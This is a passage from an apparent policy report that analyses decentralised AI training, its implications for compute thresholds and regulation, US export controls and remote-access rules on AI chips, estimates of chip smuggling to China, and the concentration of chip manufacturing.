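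A third improvement is to send data while the chips keep working. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the model into fragments and synchronises them at different times. Each site continues training while a fragment is on its way and merges the result a few steps later. INTELLECT-1 did not have this feature, so its sites trained for about 38 minutes and then stopped for about seven to exchange updates.

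All these versions require each site to hold the whole model, which rules out consumer graphics cards for large models. Pluralis Research, another start-up, splits the model's layers between machines, which pass their intermediate results to one another. This traffic grows in proportion to the model's width, while the computation grows with the square of the width, so larger models spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

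Researchers are still improving the method. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, replaces the exact averaging in step 4 with an approximate version that is less disrupted by delays and lost connections. Its tests used models of up to about a billion parameters.

### The cost in quality

While the sites train separately, their copies drift apart, and the average of their changes becomes a poorer guide than a gradient they had worked out together. From published experiments, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as reducing training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the loss with 10,000 sites is

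1.5^(log 10,000 / log 8) ≈ 6

A network of that size would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this estimate a naive extrapolation.

The real penalty at frontier scale could be smaller. Douillard and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on eight separate groups of chips, and the models scored about the same on benchmarks as conventionally trained ones, though a 1.5-fold loss of compute may be too small to show up in such scores. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites evidence that the penalty shrinks as models grow. He also warns that his efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. Any figure for thousands of sites is therefore a guess, because no one has tested those conditions.

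### The decentralised runs so far

The table compares three decentralised models with two trained in ordinary clusters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, on which random guessing scores 25%. The benchmark results come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all five models in the same way. The training compute figures come from Epoch AI for INTELLECT-1, from Rahman for Covenant-72B, and from the standard formula for the other three models.

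| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research, 2025) | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, March 2026) | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.1% |
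| K2 (LLM360) | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.6% |

INTELLECT-1 was trained at no more than 14 sites with eight H100s each. Epoch AI estimates that it would score about 98 on its Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. A conventionally trained model from the same period with similar training compute scored about the same as INTELLECT-1, which suggests that distributing the training did little to reduce performance. Consilience scored no better than chance on MMLU, though Lidin and colleagues tested a version from the project's first run.

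Earlier projects had admitted only approved participants, but anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B. At least 70 participants did, with no more than 20 contributing to any one round. To keep out bad or copied work, a program called a validator tested a sample of the updates on small amounts of data to see whether they reduced the model's error. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. In each round, they trained for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates in about 70 seconds over connections of 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up. As a result, their chips were computing about 94% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1.

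The comparison with K2 and Llama 2 isn't controlled, because the models were trained on different data with different methods. Covenant AI also had newer public data than Meta had in 2023. After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B solved 64% of a set of school mathematics problems, while K2 solved 79%. The run is good evidence that training over the internet can roughly match training on an ordinary cluster at this scale. But the scale is small, as Covenant-72B used about one eightieth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

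Covenant-72B also depended on equipment that few individuals own. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are faster than H100s. In June 2026, Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary devices, using thousands of mixed graphics processors, some of them from gaming computers, according to Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026).

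0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's record. In a press release, the company says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over ordinary 1-gigabit connections in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. It also promised to retrain the model in public and release its weights. Until outsiders can test such a model, the claim is weak evidence of what the method can do. The parameter count is also a poor guide to training compute unless the number of tokens is known.

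Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training because a machine can generate attempts at problems with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. To make INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computation as those that updated the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they say the cause might be a more general flaw in the reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect went back to a central cluster for its larger INTELLECT-3.

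### Whether decentralised training can catch up

According to Epoch AI's December 2025 forecast, the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. Frontier runs still used roughly 1,000 times more compute, but that gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would reach the frontier in five and a half years, in mid-2031.

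Epoch AI thinks slow connections are unlikely to prevent frontier training on scattered hardware, because INTELLECT-1 used only the simplest techniques for coping with them. Stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger over the same connections. Since training data normally grows in step with the model, compute would rise 64-fold. Sending data while training continues could double the model's size again and quadruple compute. Together these changes would raise a training run from 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. Epoch AI cautions that some of the techniques may fail at that scale or in combination.

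The harder problem is getting enough chips. The fastest decentralised network Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's, was about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. In theory there is plenty of spare hardware, since the largest data centre held less than 2% of the world's computing power, which was equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s. But a decentralised project can use only what owners are willing to contribute, so Epoch AI looked at how much computing power earlier projects had attracted.

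Folding@home, a project that simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, 100 days of computing would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as GPT-4's training took. Kryś and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because AI training is a very different kind of work from protein simulation.

Bitcoin is a more generous comparison because its participants earn money. They have built about $30 billion worth of equipment to run the network. The same sum would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centres, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would have been a frontier run in 2025.

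From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, and that with longer training the biggest runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute. It says this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate. At that rate, 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, so the estimate seems too long. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would by then be about 100 times larger than in 2025. The decentralised networks would have run out of contributors while still well behind. The shorter period strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion that decentralised training will not catch up this decade. Frontier companies are also unlikely to switch to training over the internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres.

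Growth may already have slowed. On Epoch AI's trend, a run of about 10^25 FLOP, 20 times Covenant-72B, should arrive by early 2027. In July 2026, Fair Observer's article, which is enthusiastic about decentralised training, still gave Covenant-72B as the record. However, these projects are few and grow in jumps, so several months without a new record is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

A decentralised network can matter for regulation without training a frontier model. If a network the size of Folding@home performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and lower training quality cut its effective compute by a factor of six, the result would be equivalent to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a single data centre. That is close to the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1. Decentralised projects also tend to publish their weights. Epoch AI therefore expects them to limit what regulation can achieve if enforcement relies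 on training taking place in large data centres.

### Training across a company's own data centres

A large company can solve the communication problem by paying for faster connections. Epoch AI has designed a ten-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would connect the sites in a ring. They would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips. In 100 days they could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the training compute of Grok 4.

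The design uses ordinary data parallelism instead of DiLoCo, so every site synchronises after every batch and the model loses no quality. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. To add no more than 5% to the training time, each synchronisation has to finish in about a quarter of a second.

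Distance alone uses up little of that time. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through fibre, so a signal crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds. Sending the gradients takes longer. With links of 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, the complete exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centres and another $150 billion for the chips.

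Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. But Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites as long as they can get enough power. Long connections can fail, each location needs its own permits, and a future training method might require more communication than a scattered system can provide. For clusters above ten gigawatts, Epoch AI expects companies to connect several sites, each using a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

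A network like this would be easy to find. Each of the 23 sites would draw hundreds of megawatts, and the company building them would have to buy millions of chips and dig trenches for thousands of kilometres of cable. A regulator would need to add up the compute at all of the company's sites, but it wouldn't have to search for hidden ones.

Google's newer method would remove one of these signs. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing connections between data centres can provide that, so a company would not need to lay new cables. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while conventional training needed 198.

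In earlier versions of DiLoCo, every site had to wait for the slowest one at the end of a round. Decoupled DiLoCo lets each group of chips continue at its own pace and send fragments of its model to a central synchroniser, so a broken chip holds up only its own group. The synchroniser combines whatever has arrived after a short wait and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. Google's researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. The decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could continue with fewer chips after a failure. In real training runs, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for the old method.

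The method can also combine different generations of chips in one run, which makes older hardware more useful. That could weaken export controls and registers that cover only the newest chips. But Google still needs large data centres, and one organisation directs the whole run.

### What scattered training does to thresholds

In the autumn of 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that scattered training could defeat compute thresholds. He discussed proposals to check only customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. Customers who knew the limit could avoid the checks by dividing their run between several providers and staying below it at each. Ball expected rapid progress in scattered training because almost everyone in AI would gain from better methods. Large companies want to pool their data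 centres, universities and start-ups want to share hardware, and Chinese developers want to make the most of the chips they can get.

Ball didn't expect leading American companies to hide their training runs, and he thought a network of millions of home computers was unlikely. He also said nobody knew whether a run could include data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B has since shown that separate owners can train a model together, and Decoupled DiLoCo has shown that one run can use different kinds of chips, though both did so at a scale far below the frontier.

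Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider fears that decentralized training will undermine compute governance overstated. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough compute to train a frontier model, even if the training were spread across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already know which customers rent a lot of compute, and they could share that information to detect a customer who had split a training run between them.

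Kryś and colleagues say that better methods make it easier to split a training run across sites, and that customer checks and monitoring are developing too slowly to deal with this. But scattered training changes where the chips are without reducing the number needed, so they expect export controls to stay relevant. The richest companies can also adopt any method that decentralised projects invent. They suggest that export controls focus more on memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers, which matter more for training once the links between sites matter less.

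Much of the disagreement arises because a threshold is used both to impose a legal duty and to find unreported training runs. The legal duty covers a developer's whole run wherever the chips are, so scattering the hardware doesn't change it. Finding unreported runs depends on someone noticing a large site or a large customer, and Ball's objection applies to this use. Heim and Pilz answer it convincingly for frontier models, which need so many chips that the buyer is hard to miss. Their answer is weaker for models trained with 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, and such models become more capable each year.

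According to the Transformer article, reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between chips than pre-training, so companies may have less need for giant sites and new cables as its share of training grows. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said in the article that researchers did not yet understand reinforcement learning well enough to predict the effect.

A fully decentralised run would also be hard to stop. A government can shut down a data centre, but Kryś and colleagues point out that a true peer-to-peer network would have no owner to hold responsible and no central machine to switch off. Covenant-72B was not yet this decentralised. Its participants exchanged updates through the storage service of one company, Cloudflare, and relied on a validator to choose which updates to use, so a government could have disrupted the run by acting against either.

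Decentralised training could spread control over AI more widely and let people contribute private data to a model without handing the data to a company. Both are reasons not to suppress it altogether. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if models trained this way stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in time.

### Countermeasures

Rahman, who works at MIRI, estimates that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed existing compute thresholds using scattered hardware that no current proposal would require it to register, although at a higher cost than in a single data centre. He then rates the measures that a government could use in response:

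| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

A chip register works especially well against scattered training because training this way is inefficient. The developer needs more chips than it would in one data centre, so it has to keep more of them out of the register. Chips that report their location would make evasion harder still, but most chips already in use can't report it.

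Rules for registering clusters are usually based only on computing speed. Rahman would add memory, because a site with more memory can hold a larger model and so contribute more to a scattered run. He suggests amending an existing speed-based proposal to require registration of any cluster with more speed or more memory than 16 H100s. He estimates that a developer would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that an illicit run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. Ordinary research workstations would stay well below the threshold.

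More sites also mean more staff, and any of them might report the operation. Rahman proposes rewards for reporting unauthorised training, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export controls. Rahman's scheme could start immediately because it requires no new hardware, but it would do little against a foreign government that runs the operation itself.

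Inspectors could follow up such reports at short notice. The United States and Russia allowed each other 18 inspections a year of their nuclear facilities under a treaty that took effect in 2011. Evidence from one site might expose the rest of a network, but newer training methods allow a run to continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends inspecting the suspected sites at the same time. Investigators could also trace spending, since a large scattered run takes many millions of dollars' worth of chips and private buyers would struggle to hide purchases of that size. Rahman advises against limiting internet speeds, which would burden everyone else, and doubts that monitoring internet traffic would work.

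These ratings are Rahman's own judgements, and nobody has tried the measures against a real scattered training run. His cost estimates also become less certain as the run gets larger. For runs above 10^26 FLOP, he is much more confident that scattered training is possible than he is in any particular cost figure. All four measures would work better if governments could track individual chips as well as large buildings.

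## Can advanced chips be kept from those a government wants to exclude?

A government can make advanced chips scarce and expensive for a rival, but US export controls on AI chips, the largest test so far, have not kept them out of China altogether. After three years of controls, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI compute, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries, and the US government moved to restrict this only in November 2026.

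### Four years of controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, introduced the controls on 7 October 2022 to stop China from buying or making advanced chips. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. Selling weaker chips to China stayed legal for much of this time. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had slowed to stay within the limits.

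In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing to the whole world. Lennart Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips freely; countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could buy none; and almost everyone else could buy them under conditions. The rule also controlled exports of unpublished model weights if training had taken more than 10^26 FLOP. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

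The Trump administration then reopened part of the Chinese market. It had eased restrictions on the H20 by July 2025. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further in January 2026, switching from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, which was one generation behind the company's best. BIS (2026) requires, among other things, that making the chips not use factory capacity needed for American customers, that the buyer have adequate security, and that an independent laboratory in the United States check each product's performance.

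Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by that month, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in stock. It is unclear how many arrived. In November 2026, Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* still described Nvidia as having lost the Chinese market.

### The rule on rented chips

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology. A company that rents remote access to a chip receives none of these, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules. It repeated that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy an H100 could apparently rent one in Malaysia.

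BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and in force since 19 November, restricts the rental of advanced chips by controlling their supply to data centres. Anyone who supplies these chips to a data centre, wherever it is, needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives companies from a listed country access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of chip performance in US export rules, and the aggregate is the sum over all the chips. The listed countries are China, Macau and more than twenty others under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. A company belongs to a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

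Several provisions block ways around the limit. An operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's chips among connected buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centres" as one, even if the link is only digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule also covers intermediaries. If a company from an unlisted country rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, the compute counts as supplied to the Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

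A data centre that begins to supply Chinese customers above the limit after buying its chips must get a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the chips from someone else. Data centres that were already doing so when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. After that they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule leaves open which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

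Suppliers have to ask data centres about their clients, and BIS expects them to obtain the data centre's own checks on each client, including who owns it. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. No licence is needed if the recipient or its parent has its headquarters in the United States, but the exporter must then file monthly reports. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter licensing. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and its control on model weights.

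One exemption covers chips that only run commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that users see. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. A cluster that recommends videos during the day and trains a language model at night would therefore need a licence.

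### What 12 million TPP amounts to

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it runs twice as fast, so the TPP stays the same. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the combined TPP of 758 H100s, or of 334 of the newer B200s, exceeds the limit.

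If a developer achieves 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s deliver

758 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company renting up to the limit could repeat that run in a little over four months, or about five and a half months if the chips ran at 30% of top speed. The same chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a full year at the higher rate, just short of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

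The limit is low by industry standards. Chips and servers at the limit would draw about one megawatt before cooling, while BIS guidance from May 2025 asked exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let many customers import more than twice the limit in computing power each year without a licence. But the limit is still too high to stop a company from training a useful model, and it applies separately to each unrelated provider. A company that rented just under the limit from ten such providers would have about 7,500 H100s.

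It could use them for ten different jobs, or try to train one model across all ten sites with a low-communication method such as DiLoCo. BIS might then argue that the shared training run had linked the data centres, but the providers would have trouble noticing the run because each would see only its own customer. The rule's wording is also unclear. BIS's introduction refers to compute supplied to "an entity" from a listed country, while law firms' summaries often say "companies", and the difference matters to a data centre with a dozen small Chinese clients.

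### Gaps and legal doubts

The largest gap in the export controls is inside the United States. A chip installed in an American data centre has not left the country, so *BIS Buys a New Toaster* concludes that a Chinese company can still rent it. Such rentals were a substantial business before the rule. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in the ChinaTalk interview that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds.

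Some of this openness may have been deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment (May 2026) suggested that unregulated cloud access let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing, preserved American cloud firms' market share and allowed the government to threaten restrictions later. There is a good argument for renting chips rather than selling them, since a provider can cut off a customer's access at any time, which nobody can do once the chip itself is in China.

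BIS's legal authority is also in dispute. The agency now says that its October 2023 wording, which restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, always covered data centres where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the compute. It invites companies that read the rule differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*).

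BIS has a stronger legal basis when it attaches conditions to a new shipment. The Carnegie Endowment thought the agency could already use such conditions to restrict remote access, though it had not historically done so. The legal basis is weaker for chips that left the United States before the rule, because the only new event is a change in who uses them.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

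Large-scale smuggling seems to have started after the October 2023 revision. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen said that there was no public evidence of it before then, but that industry sources told him of large operations by early 2024. He cited journalists who had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed deals in H100s worth more than $100 million. He also said that smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines.

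Researchers have estimated the total in different ways:

| Source | Evidence | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Press reports, online listings and a probabilistic model | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |
| Epoch AI, documented cases | Indictments and investigative reporting | Through 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, full estimate | The same cases, with an allowance for undetected smuggling | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million, 90% confidence) |

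An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the computing speed of one H100. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published the first of these estimates in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), which describes part of the method. CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per listing for whole servers and 400 for separate cards. The total came to about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable, and several sellers might have been advertising the same stock.

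The two research groups' estimates are compatible, because Epoch AI covers a longer period and counts a B200 as more than one H100. The upper half of Epoch AI's range depends on a judgement about how much smuggling has gone undetected. The documented cases alone would amount to about a quarter as much compute as China obtained from legal imports and its own factories, though some of them rest on press investigations that no court has tested.

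Official purchasing records provide firmer evidence, and they confirm that restricted chips reach institutions the controls target. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts worth millions. In November, Yang (2026) reported that universities on an American blacklist had been among the buyers of Nvidia chips. The 56 chips C4ADS found are little help in estimating the national total, however.

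Prices show how much of an obstacle the controls are. In July 2025, DIGITIMES reported that Chinese vendors were openly advertising B200s on social media, with testing and after-sales service included. A server with eight of them cost $420,000 to $490,000, about 50% above the normal price. At that markup, a fixed budget buys about a third fewer chips. One distributor had reportedly sold several hundred such servers, for nearly $400 million.

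### How much compute Chinese companies rent

The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Singh cites. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of the American cloud could already be increasing China's compute by more than 60%.

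One figure is a share of the total, and the other is an increase over everything else. Rented chips that supply a quarter of the total add a third to everything else, while an addition of 60% would make them about 38% of the total. King's figure is a scenario that depends on how much cloud capacity Chinese customers rent, and outsiders have little data on that.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 of China's H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were smuggled, roughly a third of the total, which implies a total of about two million. Rented compute equal to a quarter of that would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, so renting may matter almost as much as smuggling. The comparison is rough because the Institute's figure is a forecast for a year later. The November rule could remove only part of this rented compute, since its licence requirement doesn't cover American data centres, smaller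 rentals or recommender systems, and BIS may grant some licences.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American authorities suspect that it also sent chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Renting out the computing power appeared to be legal at the time, but sending the chips would have broken the export rules.

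Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that the US Justice and Commerce Departments have confirmed they are conducting a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list in June 2025. Commerce had started looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and its officials visited the company that same June.

The more serious claims remain allegations. An investigation published in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China, enough to buy roughly 50,000 B200s at ordinary prices. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the no-sell listing. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed.

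Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia's China loophole*, it said media claims about its business were "not supported by verifiable evidence". The two departments have promised to pursue any criminal conduct that "may have occurred", but that is not a finding that any did. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but this is not evidence of where the chips went.

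Even without a verdict, the case shows a weakness in controls that stop at the border. Export records can show that chips arrived in Malaysia, but not whether they are still there or who is using them. Prosecutors have had more success elsewhere, charging 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations.

### What the controls have cost Chinese developers

Orders for H200s are the clearest sign of unmet demand. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the reported orders for more than two million would have added about as much computing speed as the whole country had at the end of 2025. Buyers often order more than they need when they expect rationing, so true demand was probably smaller, but still far above what they could get.

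Chinese-made chips have not replaced those restricted by export controls. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

The shortage also affects services. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions when its servers neared capacity. American companies run short of capacity too, so one such pause is weak evidence. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that limited access to large-scale compute and capital was one reason Chinese companies concentrated on efficient models and on applying AI.

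Capital, which Chan mentions, makes the effect of the controls harder to judge. Chinese developers have less money than the largest American ones, and would probably have less compute even if they could buy any chip they liked. Nobody can observe how they would have done without the controls, so no one has cleanly separated the effect of the controls from the effect of having less money.

The best Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index. If export controls had severely limited their developers' access to compute, one might expect a much wider gap.

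Chinese companies may have trained these models on restricted chips, which would make the small gap weaker evidence against the controls. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Singh reports that DePue based the claim on his own research and published it in a social-media post. It needs independent confirmation. If he is right, the models' quality reflects leaks in the controls and is weak evidence of how well Chinese developers would manage without advanced chips. Distillation and better algorithms also help these developers make up for a shortage of chips.

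A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed for 100 days. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled hardware is more than 20 times that amount. Matching Grok 4's training compute, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take around 146,000 H100s for the same period. China as a whole has enough chips for that, but one company would have to gather them in a few places, and smugglers tend to sell them in lots of hundreds or thousands.

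A country can therefore be short of compute and still produce a few models close to the frontier. The shortage is more likely to limit how many experiments its developers can run, how many users they can serve, and how often they can attempt the largest training runs. Those limits help a government that wants to stay ahead, but they offer little protection against a model that takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, because 758 chips are enough for that and smugglers have probably moved several hundred times as many.

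## Will the making of AI chips stay in few hands?

Companies in the United States and allied countries will probably still make most of the world's advanced AI chips in 2030. China is building a second supply chain, but it is small so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In theory, Huawei's output would still be enough for a few training runs the size of Grok 4's, and foreign governments have little say over who gets it.

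### The supply chain, stage by stage

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, dominate the design of AI chips and pay other companies to manufacture them. Design is the easiest stage to enter, and several Chinese companies have entered it. Software is harder to replace. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has improved through years of feedback from leading AI developers, and Huawei's equivalent is far less mature. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

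Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers by projecting patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. It also makes most of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. A factory can make advanced chips on DUV machines by exposing each wafer several times, but this is slower and wastes more chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

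TSMC does about 90% of advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including older kinds of chips, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to the Tribune's *TSMC's global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). A competitor would need a great deal of money, since TSMC's capital spending was $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, as Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports.

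A competitor would also have to reach a good yield, which is the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random across a wafer, larger chips are more likely to contain one:

yield ≈ e^(−defects per unit area × chip area)

In an example from Epoch AI, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an AI chip of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of only 12%. Huawei's newest AI chip combines two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, while its predecessor used two of about 665. At that defect density, the smaller size would raise the yield of each piece from 18% to 35%.

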